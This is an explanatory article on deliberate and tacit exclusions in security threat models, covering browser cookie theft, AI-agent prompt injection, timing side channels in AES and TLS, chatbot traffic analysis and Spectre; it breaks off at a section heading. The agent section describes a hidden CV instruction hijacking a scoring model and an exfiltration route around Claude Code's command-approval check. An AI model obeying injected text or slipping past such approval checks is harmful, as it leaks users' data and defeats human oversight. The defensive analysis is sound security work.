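# Out-of-scope assumptions in security threat models and how AI agents are attacked through them

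## What a threat model leaves out, and why it has to

A threat model states what a system protects, from which attackers, and on what assumptions. Engineers use it to decide which defences to build. An exclusion is an attack, attacker or condition that the threat model does not require the system to defend against. Every threat model has exclusions, and in a good one they are deliberate. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) advises writers of internet standards on the discussion of security that every standard must include. It gives a threat model two purposes: to identify the threats that concern the designers, and to put other threats explicitly out of scope.

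### A small example: the login cookie

When someone logs in to a website, the browser stores a small piece of data called a cookie, which it shows to the site on later visits in place of the password. Anyone who copies the cookie can often use the account. A threat model for this one feature might run as follows:

- The assets are the cookies and, through them, the user's accounts.
- The attackers are people who run hostile websites, and other people with their own accounts on the same computer.
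- The trust boundaries are the lines where data or requests pass between parts that the designers trust differently. One separates each website from the others, so that a page from one site cannot read another site's cookies. Another separates the computer's user accounts.
- The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the security to hold. Here it includes the browser's own code, the operating system and the hardware.
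- The main assumption is that no hostile program already runs under the user's own account.

Developers of real browsers make that assumption too. The *Chrome Security FAQ* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, excludes from Chrome's threat model attackers who have logged in as the user and malware that runs with the user's privileges. Such an attacker can replace the browser's program files, change its settings and read anything the user can read. The FAQ concludes that no application could seriously promise to resist this.

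### Why something always stays outside

Any security check has to run on something. The browser's checks run on the operating system, whose own checks run on the processor. Designers can add a further check underneath, but then they have to trust whatever performs it. They can shrink or move the trusted computing base, which is the set of components they have to trust, but they cannot eliminate it.

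A threat model also has to limit the attacker resources it covers. Rescorla and Korver observed that nearly every system is vulnerable to a sufficiently dedicated and resourceful attacker, so a promise of security without limits would be false. Their internet threat model assumes that the attacker has almost complete control of the network and can read, delete and forge messages, but that nobody has compromised the computers at either end. They thought protection after such a compromise "extraordinarily difficult", although a good protocol could limit the damage. *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model* (Arkko and Farrell, 2021) proposed revisiting the assumption about endpoints, because users often need protection from endpoints that are compromised, malicious or serving other interests.

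Designers exclude things for four main reasons, and Chromium's FAQ has an example of each.

Developers may leave an attack out of a threat model because they think it infeasible. For example, a common programming error makes a program read or write memory near address zero. The Chromium developers do not count this as a security bug when the distance from zero is small and fixed. Every operating system that Chrome supports leaves at least the first 32 kilobytes of addresses empty, so the program only crashes. The error does count if the distance exceeds 32 kilobytes or an attacker might control it. This exclusion is careful because anyone can see which fact about operating systems it depends on.

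A threat model may leave out a threat because someone else is responsible for handling it. Other companies build products from Chromium's code with different compilers and settings, and a bug that is harmless in Chrome may be dangerous in theirs. The Chromium developers leave it to those companies to know what they ship. Similarly, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) leaves out attacks on the agents' web management pages because web security research already covers them. Such exclusions leave users unprotected unless the other party knows it is responsible and does the work.

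A threat model may leave out an attack because the drawbacks of defending against it outweigh the benefit. A website can sometimes tell from how quickly an item loads whether the browser already holds a copy, and so whether the user has visited another site. A browser could prevent this by ignoring its stored copies, but pages would load more slowly. The FAQ advises worried users to delete their history or browse privately.

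A threat model may also exclude an attack because no defence is known, as with malware running as the user. Such an exclusion can be sound even when the attack is common. Criminals use malware called infostealers to copy login cookies in bulk. Google (2024) explained that the encryption Windows offered to applications protected cookies from other users of the machine, but not from a malicious program running as the logged-in user. Chrome 127 therefore added a privileged service that checks which application is requesting decryption before it decrypts. Malware then had to gain system privileges or insert itself into Chrome, and antivirus software can detect either more easily. Google presented the change as a way to make attacks harder, and acknowledged that malware with high enough privileges could get past it.

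Two years later, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, still saw no reliable way to stop cookie theft with software alone on any operating system. Their system instead makes stolen cookies less useful. The computer's security chip holds a secret key that malware cannot export, and the website issues new short-lived cookies only while the browser can prove that it has the key, so a stolen cookie soon expires. Google has seen a "significant reduction" in session theft where the system is in use, though it gives no figure. The company spent years reducing the harm from an attack that its browser's threat model excludes, which suggests that an attack can matter even when it is out of scope.

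### Declared, tacit and reporting exclusions

"Exclusion" can mean three things. A declared exclusion is put in writing by the designers, as the Chromium developers did with infected machines. A tacit assumption is a condition that the system's security depends on but nobody wrote down. A reporting exclusion is a class of report that a vendor will not treat as a vulnerability, though the vendor may still recognise the threat it describes.

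Vendors write reporting exclusions to sort incoming reports. These exclusions are the easiest to misread because they sound like judgments about danger. Under Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows, a reported flaw gets no security update by default unless it violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or feature and is severe enough. A later version of Windows may still fix it. The criteria exclude many protective features, including User Account Control, which prompts for consent before a program makes system-wide changes, and the random arrangement of memory that makes many attacks harder. Microsoft keeps improving many of these features and pays researchers for ways around some of them.

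Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*, which underlies this sorting, is narrower than everyday usage because it covers only weaknesses that the developer did not intend. Under this definition, a product that deliberately uses a 40-bit cipher has no vulnerability, even though the protection is inadequate for some purposes, but a product whose 256-bit cipher discards half the key by mistake does have one. The second product is still far harder to break, because 128 bits of its key remain. Microsoft acknowledges this and says the definition is a tool for deciding what to patch, not a warranty.

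A vendor can therefore reject a class of reports without claiming that the attack won't happen. Researchers often report attacks that start from the user's own machine. The Microsoft Edge team's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* explains why these reports earn no reward, but infostealers do succeed from the same starting point.

The opposite confusion is also possible. Fingerprinting means recognising a browser by its particular combination of settings and features. In August 2019 the Chromium developers added it to their threat model, but as a privacy bug, which earns no security reward. Elsewhere in the same FAQ, they discuss fingerprinting and other privacy issues under the heading "Areas outside Chrome's Threat Model". A reader could conclude that fingerprinting is in scope or out of scope, depending on which passage they read.

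Customers can miss an exclusion even when the vendor has declared it. Microsoft counts Windows administrators as part of the trusted computing base, so it does not treat the line between an administrator and the kernel, the core of the operating system, as a security boundary. It also offers Shielded Virtual Machines, a feature meant to help protect a virtual machine's secrets from malicious administrators of the host. That feature depends on an administrator being unable to compromise the kernel. Microsoft states that it therefore does not patch bypasses of the feature by default, but a customer who read only the feature's goal would not know this.

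Microsoft also has a rule that no component of Windows is a security boundary unless the company has named it as one, which leaves less room for tacit assumptions. Most software has no such rule, and people tend to discover its tacit assumptions when an attack violates them.

### What AI agents change

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions it can call to do things like search a mailbox or write a file. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic loop, in which the user states a task in ordinary language and the model calls one tool after another until it has finished. For example, if a user asked for a summary of everything in recent email about an event, saved to a file, the agent would search the mailbox, read the messages and write the file without further help.

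MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect AI agents to tools and data. The Model Context Protocol specification warns that tools amount to arbitrary code execution and says that users must consent before an agent invokes one. It also says that the protocol itself cannot enforce this, so it excludes enforcement as the responsibility of the developers who build on it. That responsibility is spread across a very large number of developers, who were downloading MCP's main software kits close to half a billion times a month when its maintainers announced the July release of the Model Context Protocol (2026).

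Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in material an AI system reads, and that the system then follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. NIST, the US standards institute, calls the result agent hijacking when the system is an agent with tools.

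Databases once had a problem that looks similar. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and badly written websites ran them. The fix was to pass the user's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database could never execute it. Language models have no equivalent separation. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's CV all arrive as one stream of tokens, or fragments of text, and the model predicts what comes next. Training and labelling can make a model less likely to obey instructions in the CV, but neither guarantees that it won't. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way the database problem was. He also notes that developers join their own instructions to untrusted content and then use the model's answer on the tacit assumption that a robust boundary kept the two apart.

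Nobody has supplied that boundary since. In June, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of the software security organisation OWASP still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". By August, criminals were developing tools to exploit it, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). Designers also cannot simply forbid agents to take instructions from outside. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation is outside text, and an agent that ignored it could not use the tool.

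The other strain comes from the agent acting with its user's permissions, often through accounts where the user is already logged in. In the browser example, the boundary between websites stops a hostile page from reading the user's webmail. But an agent working in that browser may read the hostile page and then open the webmail, both with the user's permission. If text on the page has redirected the agent, its request to the webmail site looks like an ordinary one from the user. The boundary still works as designed, but it doesn't stop the attack.

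The Chromium developers have begun to define what counts as a security bug in Chrome's own AI features. It may be a security bug if page content makes the model take unintended actions or leak information, but not if the content only influences the model's output. They do not count a failure to filter out invisible text as a vulnerability, because they consider it impossible to catch in every case. They also trust whatever the user enters, including a malicious prompt that someone has tricked the user into pasting.

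Researchers now disagree about where the trusted computing base lies. In many agents it includes the model, because nothing else decides whether an action is allowed. Christodorescu and colleagues object that a guard which correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests leaves 1% for attackers to find and reuse. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for treating the model as untrusted and having ordinary deterministic software check each action before it happens.

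This seems right but incomplete, because the outside checker also needs a way to determine what to allow. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can set its permissions before anyone installs it, but an agent's purpose changes with each request. If the user asks it to comment on one issue in a software project, it needs permission to write only in that issue's comment box. The next request may require different permissions.

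A checker can also rest on unstated assumptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations. This protection depended on every exempt command being harmless, but one of them was a routine network utility whose address lookups could carry secrets out.

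NIST (2026) asked companies and researchers in January how to secure AI agents. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the reply from the AI company Perplexity, names three assumptions that agents change: that code and data are separate, that each part of a system has clear limits on its authority, and that programs run predictably. Security designs have relied on these assumptions for so long that a designer could easily leave them out of a written threat model.

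### How an exclusion can fail

When an attack succeeds at a point that a threat model left out, there are at least three possible explanations. The exclusion may have been wrong from the start, because the attack was already practical and the designers misjudged it or did not look. It may have been reasonable at first but become outdated as hardware improved, attackers learned, or people put the system to new uses. Or it may have been sound all along, but the people who relied on the system never saw the exclusion and used the system where its assumptions did not hold.

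The theft of login cookies looks mostly like a case where the reasoning was sound but didn't reach the people it affected. The Chromium developers' argument about malware still holds, but few people who lose an account to an infostealer will have read a browser's security FAQ. Prompt injection is harder to classify, since many developers never excluded it. Telling the explanations apart requires dated evidence of what researchers had published when the designers set the scope, what changed afterwards, and whether the people harmed could have known what was out of scope. Eight cases, from timing attacks on encryption in the 1990s to current defences for AI agents, are documented well enough to attempt this.

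## Timing channels in encryption, from AES and TLS to chatbot traffic

The oldest of the eight cases dates back to *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), in which the computer scientist Butler Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it passes nothing to the program's owner. Even if the program can't write files or send messages, it can make the machine busier and quieter in a pattern, which a second program on the same machine can detect from the speed of its own work. Lampson called this a covert channel, a route that nobody intended for carrying information. Closing every such channel could take a lot of resources, so he suggested that designers might settle for limiting how much information the channels could carry.

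Lampson's program leaks on purpose, but an honest program can leak by accident through a side channel. A side channel reveals secrets through a system's physical or observable behaviour, such as timing, rather than through its intended output. *A Survey of Microarchitectural Side-channel Vulnerabilities, Attacks and Defenses in Cryptography* (2021) dates side-channel attacks to 1996, when the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that timing measurements were enough to recover an entire secret key.

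### How running time reveals a key

Kocher's examples included RSA, in which the key holder raises a number to a secret exponent. A simple program works through the exponent one binary digit at a time. It squares its running result at each digit and does an extra multiplication when the digit is 1. The total time therefore hints at how many 1s the exponent contains.

An attacker can use statistics to find out which digits are 1, because the time a multiplication takes depends slightly on the numbers involved. An attacker who knows the inputs to many operations, and has timed each one, can guess a digit and calculate how long that step would have taken for each input. The calculated times account for part of the variation in the measured totals only if the guess is right. The attacker then moves on to the next digit. An exponent of 1,000 binary digits takes about a thousand such guesses, whereas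 trying every possible exponent would take up to 2^1000.

Other activity on the machine or the network adds noise, but the attacker can average over repeated measurements. The error of an average falls with the square root of the number of measurements, so a timing difference one tenth the size takes roughly a hundred times as many measurements to detect. A smaller leak may still be exploitable with enough measurements.

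Before 1996, cryptographers usually analysed their ciphers against an attacker who saw only inputs and outputs, tacitly assuming that the device revealed nothing else. After that, designers had to take a position on timing, and the people behind three widely used standards put theirs in writing.

### AES and the processor's cache

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the cipher that protects most web traffic, Wi-Fi and payment cards. NIST chose it in 2000 from a design called Rijndael, which won an open competition. The evaluators considered timing attacks in their *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, which sorted the five finalists' basic operations by how hard each was to protect. The first entry was "Table lookup: not vulnerable to timing attacks". NIST had made the same statement in its 1999 *Status Report on the First Round*.

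The statement mattered when comparing the finalists because Rijndael and Serpent used only table lookups and other operations that the evaluators thought easiest to defend. MARS and RC6 also used multiplications or variable rotations, which the evaluators thought hardest to defend.

AES software looks up precomputed values in tables, at positions that depend on the key and the data. This is harmless if every lookup takes the same time, as it may on a simple chip. But desktop and server processors keep recently used memory in a small, fast store called a cache, and they read an entry faster if it is already there. The time an encryption takes then depends on which entries it uses, and therefore on the key.

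In 2005 the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein used this effect to recover an AES key from a server. His *AES timing variability at a glance* plots timings for common AES software on processors from AMD, Intel, IBM and Sun. The timings varied with the data on a wide range of machines, even when the measuring program did nothing special to push table entries out of the cache. NIST and Rijndael's designers had claimed that lookups could easily run in constant time, and Bernstein wrote that this claim "was, and is, incorrect".

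The key recovery was a laboratory result, and cryptographers disagreed about its significance. In *AES cache timing attack*, a mailing-list discussion from June 2005, Hal Finney called the attack "pretty alarming" but noted that Bernstein's "somewhat artificial server" reported its own timings. An attacker on a typical remote server would need more requests to average out the noise. Another participant doubted that the attack mattered much in practice and saw no reason to give up table lookups, since in many situations nobody could exploit them. That objection was reasonable for a distant attacker but weaker for one who could run a program on the same machine. Other researchers later extracted a complete AES key from Linux's disk encryption by observing the cache from another process.

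NIST eventually revisited the judgement. In its *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, Mouha (2021) wrote that the statement about lookups "may not apply" on platforms with a cache. The best mathematical attacks on 128-bit AES still take about as much work as trying all 2^128 keys, which is infeasible, but a cache-timing attack on a vulnerable implementation can take minutes. Programmers have since written AES software that avoids the problem. Intel also added AES instructions to its processors, partly to eliminate timing attacks, and virtually all modern 64-bit processors now have such instructions.

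This exclusion seems to have been wrong from the start, at least for ordinary computers, which already had caches in 2000. Kocher's 1996 paper had listed cache hits among the reasons running times vary. The evaluators cautioned that vulnerability to timing depends on the implementation, but this would not have told a programmer that the lookups were the risk. A statement that lookups resist timing attacks "on processors without a cache" would have given readers a condition to check, as the Chromium developers did for crashes near address zero. Attackers later exploited caches more widely, including in Spectre attacks, which use them to leak secrets.

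### TLS 1.2 and a leak thought too small to use

TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, often uses AES as its cipher. It splits the data into records. In CBC mode, which Lucky Thirteen attacked, the sender computes a short tag that lets the receiver detect tampering, adds padding to fill the cipher's last block, and then encrypts everything. Cloudflare's *Padding oracles and the decline of CBC mode ciphersuites* explains that this order is weak because the sender adds the padding after computing the tag, so the tag does not protect the padding. The receiver has to decrypt the record and examine the padding before it can check whether anyone has altered the record.

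An attacker can alter an encrypted record and measure how long the server takes to reject it. If the server rejects bad padding faster than a bad authentication tag, the attacker learns something about the decrypted bytes, and enough repetitions reveal the text. Researchers had demonstrated such an attack by 2003. In the TLS 1.2 standard, *RFC 5246*, Dierks and Rescorla (2008) therefore told developers to compute the tag even when the padding was wrong, so that both failures would take nearly the same time.

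They acknowledged that a small timing difference would remain, because computing a tag takes somewhat longer for a longer message, but they explicitly excluded it because they did not believe that anyone could exploit it. They reasoned that the remaining signal was small and that the tag algorithms process data in large blocks, so a few bytes more or less usually make no difference to the time.

In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson of Royal Holloway, University of London, published *Lucky Thirteen*, which showed that the large blocks could help the attacker. A message that just fits within a certain number of blocks takes one fewer step to process than a message one byte longer. The attacker can make the decrypted padding determine whether the message exceeds that length. The title refers to the 13 bytes of header information that the tag also covers, which happen to put the cutoff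 at a length convenient for the attack.

In the experiments, the attacker was between the client and the server, on the server's local network, and measured timing differences of around a microsecond or less. TLS ends a session after a failed check, so the attacker gets only one measurement per session and needs the client to send the same secret, such as a login cookie, repeatedly. The basic attack took about 2^23 (8.4 million) sessions to recover one block of text. If the attacker knew that the text used base64, a common encoding with only 64 characters, this fell to about 2^19 (524,000). If the attacker already knew one of the last two bytes in the block, each further byte took about 2^13 (8,192) sessions. A hostile web page could make a victim's browser open the sessions automatically.

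An attack that needs millions of failed connections on a local network is still difficult, and a careful operator might notice it. The standard's prediction may have been roughly right for ordinary criminals in 2008. But Dierks and Rescorla assessed the size of the signal without limiting the number of attempts, and an attacker can make up for a weaker signal with more attempts. They also had some warning, since by 2003 researchers had used timing to extract private keys from a web server across a local network.

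The repair was awkward because servers had to keep accepting the old record format. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, wrote on his blog ImperialViolet (2013) that the program must execute the same instructions and touch the same memory locations for every possible value of the secret data. This requirement covers both the extra step that Lucky Thirteen measured and the cache effect in AES. Langley warned of "a great temptation" to remove the most glaring leaks and hope that the rest was too small to matter. But in DTLS, a version of TLS for connections that tolerate lost messages, attackers could amplify any timing difference.

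A cleaner solution was for the sender to encrypt first and compute the tag afterwards, so that the receiver could reject an altered record before decrypting it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, specified this as an optional extension in *RFC 7366* (2014). Cloudflare found that developers rarely implemented it, and variants of the attack could survive where they didn't. Trusted Firmware, the project that maintains the Mbed TLS library, later fixed one in which an attacker on the same machine used the state of the cache to measure the tag computation exactly. TLS 1.3 dropped the vulnerable construction in 2018.

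### TLS 1.3 and the size of chatbot messages

TLS 1.3 left a different channel open, the length and timing of encrypted records. Its standard, RFC 8446, which Rescorla also wrote, warns in an appendix that observers can learn from both, and the protocol has no specific defence against this. Applications can pad messages to hide their true length, but the protocol leaves them to decide when and how much, since strong protection would add traffic and delay.

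For a web page or a file, the total length may reveal little. Chatbots made the channel more informative because they stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as the model produces it. The ciphers in common use preserve length:

size of encrypted data = size of original data + a constant

Someone who can see the encrypted packets can therefore tell roughly how long each piece of the answer is and when it arrived. By 2024 researchers had used these lengths to reconstruct parts of chatbot answers, and Cloudflare had begun padding the output of its own AI products in response.

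In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked whether an observer could recognise the topic of a question, even where the provider grouped several tokens together. Their attacker is an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same Wi-Fi network who can record traffic but not decrypt it. The two Microsoft researchers tested 28 models on commercial services. They sent each model 100 wordings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the sizes of the encrypted pieces and the gaps between them, and trained three kinds of machine-learning classifier to separate the money-laundering conversations from the rest. They kept 20 of the 100 wordings out of training to test whether the classifiers could recognise the topic in new wordings.

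The researchers scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are really about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. Making a classifier stricter usually raises precision and lowers recall, and the curve plots precision against recall at every level of strictness. A perfect classifier has an area of 100%, and the researchers put random guessing at 50%.

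The best classifier scored 98% or more on 13 of the 28 models. The paper's text puts 17 models above 98%, but in its results table 17 is the number above 97%. Mistral Large was the most exposed, at 100.0% from packet sizes alone. Scores were between 81.9% and 84.0% for three Google Gemini models, and 71.2% and 77.5% for two Amazon Nova models. How a provider delivers text probably matters as well as the model, because the score for GPT-4o mini was 98.6% when OpenAI served it and 93.4% when Microsoft did.

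These scores come from data in which nearly half the conversations were about money laundering. In real surveillance the topic would be rare, so even a few false alarms per thousand conversations would far outnumber the correct ones. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a population with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at settings that caught 5% to 20% of the target conversations. For eight of those, it was still 100% when the classifier caught half. For another eight models, precision was no more than 2.3% when the classifier caught 5%, so nearly every alarm would be false.

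The 100% figures are less secure than they look. If the classifier catches a share *r* of the target conversations and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then at this ratio

precision = *r* / (*r* + 10,000*f*)

Precision of 100% requires *f* to be zero. The researchers had at most 11,716 unrelated conversations per model for measuring *f*. Even if they had tested on all of them, one false alarm would have cut the precision at 20% recall from 100% to 19%. That sample is too small to show that false alarms are rarer than one in 10,000. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the figures conservatively for a similar reason, and Microsoft described them as projections when it announced the work.

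A real attacker would also probably do better. In a larger experiment with GPT-4o, the classifiers kept improving with more training data, and an observer could combine several conversations by one user, which the researchers did not try. However, they tested only one topic against general questions, so it is unclear how often the classifier would confuse money laundering with a topic such as tax law.

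### What the providers did, and how much it helped

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to make changes, and several never answered. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already sent tokens in groups, which hides some detail, but the researchers thought these companies had probably done it to reduce network events or screen updates rather than for security.

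That history suggests the third exclusion failed because the warning did not reach the people it concerned. The TLS 1.3 standard described the leak correctly and provided a tool against it. Until someone demonstrated an attack, most chatbot providers either did not know they were responsible for using the tool or did not think it was worth using.

The researchers measured three defences on GPT-4o mini, which proved hard to protect:

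| Defence | Served by | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding text of random length to each piece | Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting dummy packets at random intervals | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The defences helped other models more. In simulations, sending tokens in groups of at least five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. Adding dummy packets reduced the score for xAI's Grok 3 Mini from 90.0% to 72.1% when the classifier used packet sizes alone, though this defence typically doubles or triples the traffic.

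Microsoft said that its padding had reduced the attack to a level it no longer considered a practical risk, which is surprising given a score of 92.9%. The projection offers some support for this claim. The five models that scored between about 90% and 93% without any of these new defences all had a projected precision of 2.3% or less when the classifier caught a tenth of the target conversations. A modest fall in the score may therefore remove most of the attack's value for mass surveillance. It would help much less against an observer who already suspects one person and can tolerate false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or were more cautious than Microsoft was in its announcement, and wrote that better methods could change the assessment.

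*NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a language-model application and found full protection in only one. TLS 1.3 leaves the problem to application developers. Large vendors can add padding, but most companies that build on those vendors' models cannot, because they would have to change how the vendor streams its output.

The same researchers tried to recover whole conversations rather than topics. Their method compares a victim's traffic with examples the attacker has collected from the same application, and uses language models to propose text that would fit. In tests on medical and legal applications, it recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation on average. In these tests, the attacker knew which model the victim was using and could query the same application freely. The researchers also counted a reconstruction as successful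 once it reached 50% similarity in meaning to the original, so a successful reconstruction could still be far from a transcript.

### Traffic from AI agents

Agents may be easier to recognise than chatbots, because searching the web, running code and producing an image each give the traffic a different timing pattern. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, trained a classifier to identify which of 50 agents had produced a sample of encrypted traffic. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.866 out of 1.

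They then guessed each person's line of work, out of 12 broad categories, from the mix of agents that person used. The right category was among the first three guesses for 73.9% of 3,306 simulated users, compared with about a quarter for three random guesses. These users had occupations with high exposure to language models. Across all 923 occupations in the dataset, accuracy fell to 58.9%. For 49 real participants, accuracy was 69.1%, based on their preferences among agents. An observer could learn more sensitive things the same way, for instance from someone's repeated use of a medical diagnosis agent.

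Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues released 60,000 recorded interactions with ten models in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (September 2026). The prompts fell into six categories, such as summarising, writing code and mathematical reasoning. Their classifier used only the traffic from the model to the user, and it identified the category of prompts absent from its training data 67.4% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing. The abstract gives 76.7%, but the detailed results support the lower figure. The researchers ignored the user's side of the traffic because prompt length differed between categories and was enough on its own to identify them with 51.7% accuracy.

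This result was obtained under more artificial conditions than Whisper Leak's. McDonald and Bar Or recorded traffic from commercial services, while Pouryousef and colleagues ran their models on their own server and used just 60 prompts. Their attacker also knows in advance that every conversation belongs to one of the six categories, and can tell exactly where each conversation begins and ends.

Similar recordings of teams of agents covered ten kinds of task, from fixing software bugs to analysing contracts. From all the agents' traffic to the model, the classifier identified the task with 85.3% or 86.0% accuracy, depending on how the team was organised. From a single agent's traffic, its accuracy was 66.5% or 78.0%. When the classifier was trained on one form of organisation and tested on the other, accuracy fell to 52%, still well above the 10% expected from guessing.

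Padding would hide only part of this information. When the researchers removed every feature based on packet size or data volume, they could still identify the task from the timing and order of the exchanges with 54.0% to 58.7% accuracy. To conceal what a team of agents was doing, a developer would also have to disguise the timing and order of its exchanges, and accept the resulting delay. Some formal models of agent security treat attackers who measure timing as out of scope.

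## Spectre: secrets leaked by speculative execution

The attacks on AES and TLS measured work the programs were supposed to do, so programmers could find and harden the routines that handled secrets. In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit work a processor does by mistake and then discards. Nearly every fast processor was vulnerable. A program could leak a secret even if its code had no errors and it was not using the secret at the time.

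### Architecture and microarchitecture

A processor's architecture is the specification programmers rely on. It lists the available instructions and the result each must produce. The microarchitecture is the hardware in a particular chip that produces those results. Two chips with the same architecture can run the same programs, even if one has a larger cache or executes instructions in a different order.

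Much of this machinery exists to keep the processor from waiting. Programs often reach a branch, where the next instruction depends on some condition. If the condition involves a value in main memory, fetching it may take several hundred clock cycles. In speculative execution, the processor saves a checkpoint, predicts from past behaviour which way the branch will go, and continues along that path in the meantime. If the prediction is right, the processor keeps the work; otherwise, it returns to the checkpoint and takes the other path. The program gets the same result either way.

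Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019), in *Spectre is here to stay*, describe the relationship with a function *R*, which gives the architectural state that each microarchitectural state represents. Many microarchitectural states can represent the same architectural state:

*R*(*μ*₁) = *R*(*μ*₂) = *σ*

For example, *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ might contain the same program data but differ in whether one item is in the cache. A chip is correct if its states always represent the right sequence of architectural states, even if it runs the next step faster from *μ*₁ than from *μ*₂. A program with a clock can then tell *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ apart, although they represent the same architectural state.

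Security proofs and sandboxes generally covered only *σ*. A sandbox confines untrusted code, such as the JavaScript on a web page. V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, adds checks to that code so that it can access only its own data. Chrome's developers relied on such checks when they let pages from different websites share a process, which is a running program with its own area of memory. Researchers had gone further and built operating systems in which all programs shared one area of memory and only the programming language kept them apart. The proofs behind such designs could be valid and still miss a leak, because they did not model caches or clocks.

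### How a bounds check fails

*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known case. Suppose a program keeps a list of 16 items and lets outsiders request an item by its position. The program first checks that the position is within the list. Without this bounds check, someone could request position 5,000 and make the program read whatever was stored there, perhaps part of a password.

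An attacker makes a series of valid requests, which train the processor to predict that the check will succeed. The attacker then requests a position far outside the list while the list's length is not in the cache. As the processor waits for the length from main memory, it predicts that the position is valid and reads the secret stored there. Vulnerable code uses the item it read to choose an entry in a second table, so the processor looks up an entry that depends on the secret.

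When the length arrives, the processor discards the secret and everything calculated from it, so the forbidden read leaves no trace in the architectural state. However, the table entry is still in the cache, where the processor can read it faster than the other entries. The attacker learns the secret by finding out which entry is fastest to read.

Kocher and colleagues confirmed the vulnerability on processors from Intel, AMD, Samsung and Qualcomm. Their unoptimised demonstration read about 10 kilobytes per second on a Surface Pro 3 tablet. They also wrote JavaScript that could read private memory from the Chrome process running it. Google Project Zero, a security research team that discovered the problem independently, read Linux kernel memory at around 2,000 bytes per second.

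In a second variant, the attacker's program trains the processor's predictions so that a different program briefly jumps to instructions the attacker chose. This can work between separate processes because they share the processor's predictor and cache. In a demonstration on Windows, Kocher and colleagues also relied on system code that both programs shared in memory, and monitored that memory for the trace left in the cache.

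Researchers announced Meltdown at the same time as Spectre. It used a flaw in Intel processors that let an ordinary program's discarded instructions read kernel memory without misleading the branch predictor. Operating systems could block Meltdown by removing kernel memory from each program's address space, the range of memory the program can refer to, but this did not stop Spectre.

### An assumption nobody wrote down

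Kocher and colleagues identified that sandboxes, memory-safe languages and process separation all assume that "the CPU will faithfully execute software, including its safety checks". With AES, NIST's evaluators had published a statement about table lookups that other people could test and refute. Designers who relied on the processor to cleanly discard the results of incorrect speculation had mostly left that assumption unstated, so critics had no similar statement to examine.

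The assumption was false from the start, because processors could already leak secrets through speculative execution. Mcilroy and colleagues call Spectre a design flaw rather than a bug, and write that "top minds" overlooked it for decades.

Warnings had appeared years earlier. By 2005 researchers had recovered encryption keys from cache timings, and in 2007 others showed that the branch predictor could reveal keys too. A 2016 paper by Ge, Yarom and Heiser was titled *Your processor leaks information - and there's nothing you can do about it*. In July 2017 a researcher named Fogh published a failed attempt to read kernel memory from an ordinary program. Before Spectre, Chrome's developers had also made the browser's clock less precise to discourage timing attacks by web pages.

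Spectre's discoverers saw that an attacker could make the processor mistakenly fetch data that was just sitting in memory, then recover it through a well-known side channel. Earlier attacks had observed computations that the victim meant to perform, so side channels had looked like a problem for encryption software and a few other programs that did heavy work on secrets. Data sitting in memory had seemed safe.

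A written threat model might have helped if it had stated the assumption that discarded instructions leave nothing another program can detect. Engineers could then have asked the chip makers whether this was true. But someone would have had to think of the problem to write the assumption down, and outsiders would have struggled to test it because the makers kept many details of their chips secret.

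A broader statement would have been easier to write and perhaps more useful: "Within a process, only our own checks separate one website's data from another's." This separation was recognizably fragile even without foreseeing Spectre, since a bug in the checks could break it. Chrome's security team had already spent several years working on separate processes for websites, originally because of such bugs. Better documentation would probably have helped people respond to Spectre faster more than it would have helped them predict it.

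Kocher and colleagues also argued that chip makers should specify in their architectures what information a processor may and may not leak, so that hardware and software developers would work from the same assumptions.

### Why coarser clocks and safer code were not enough

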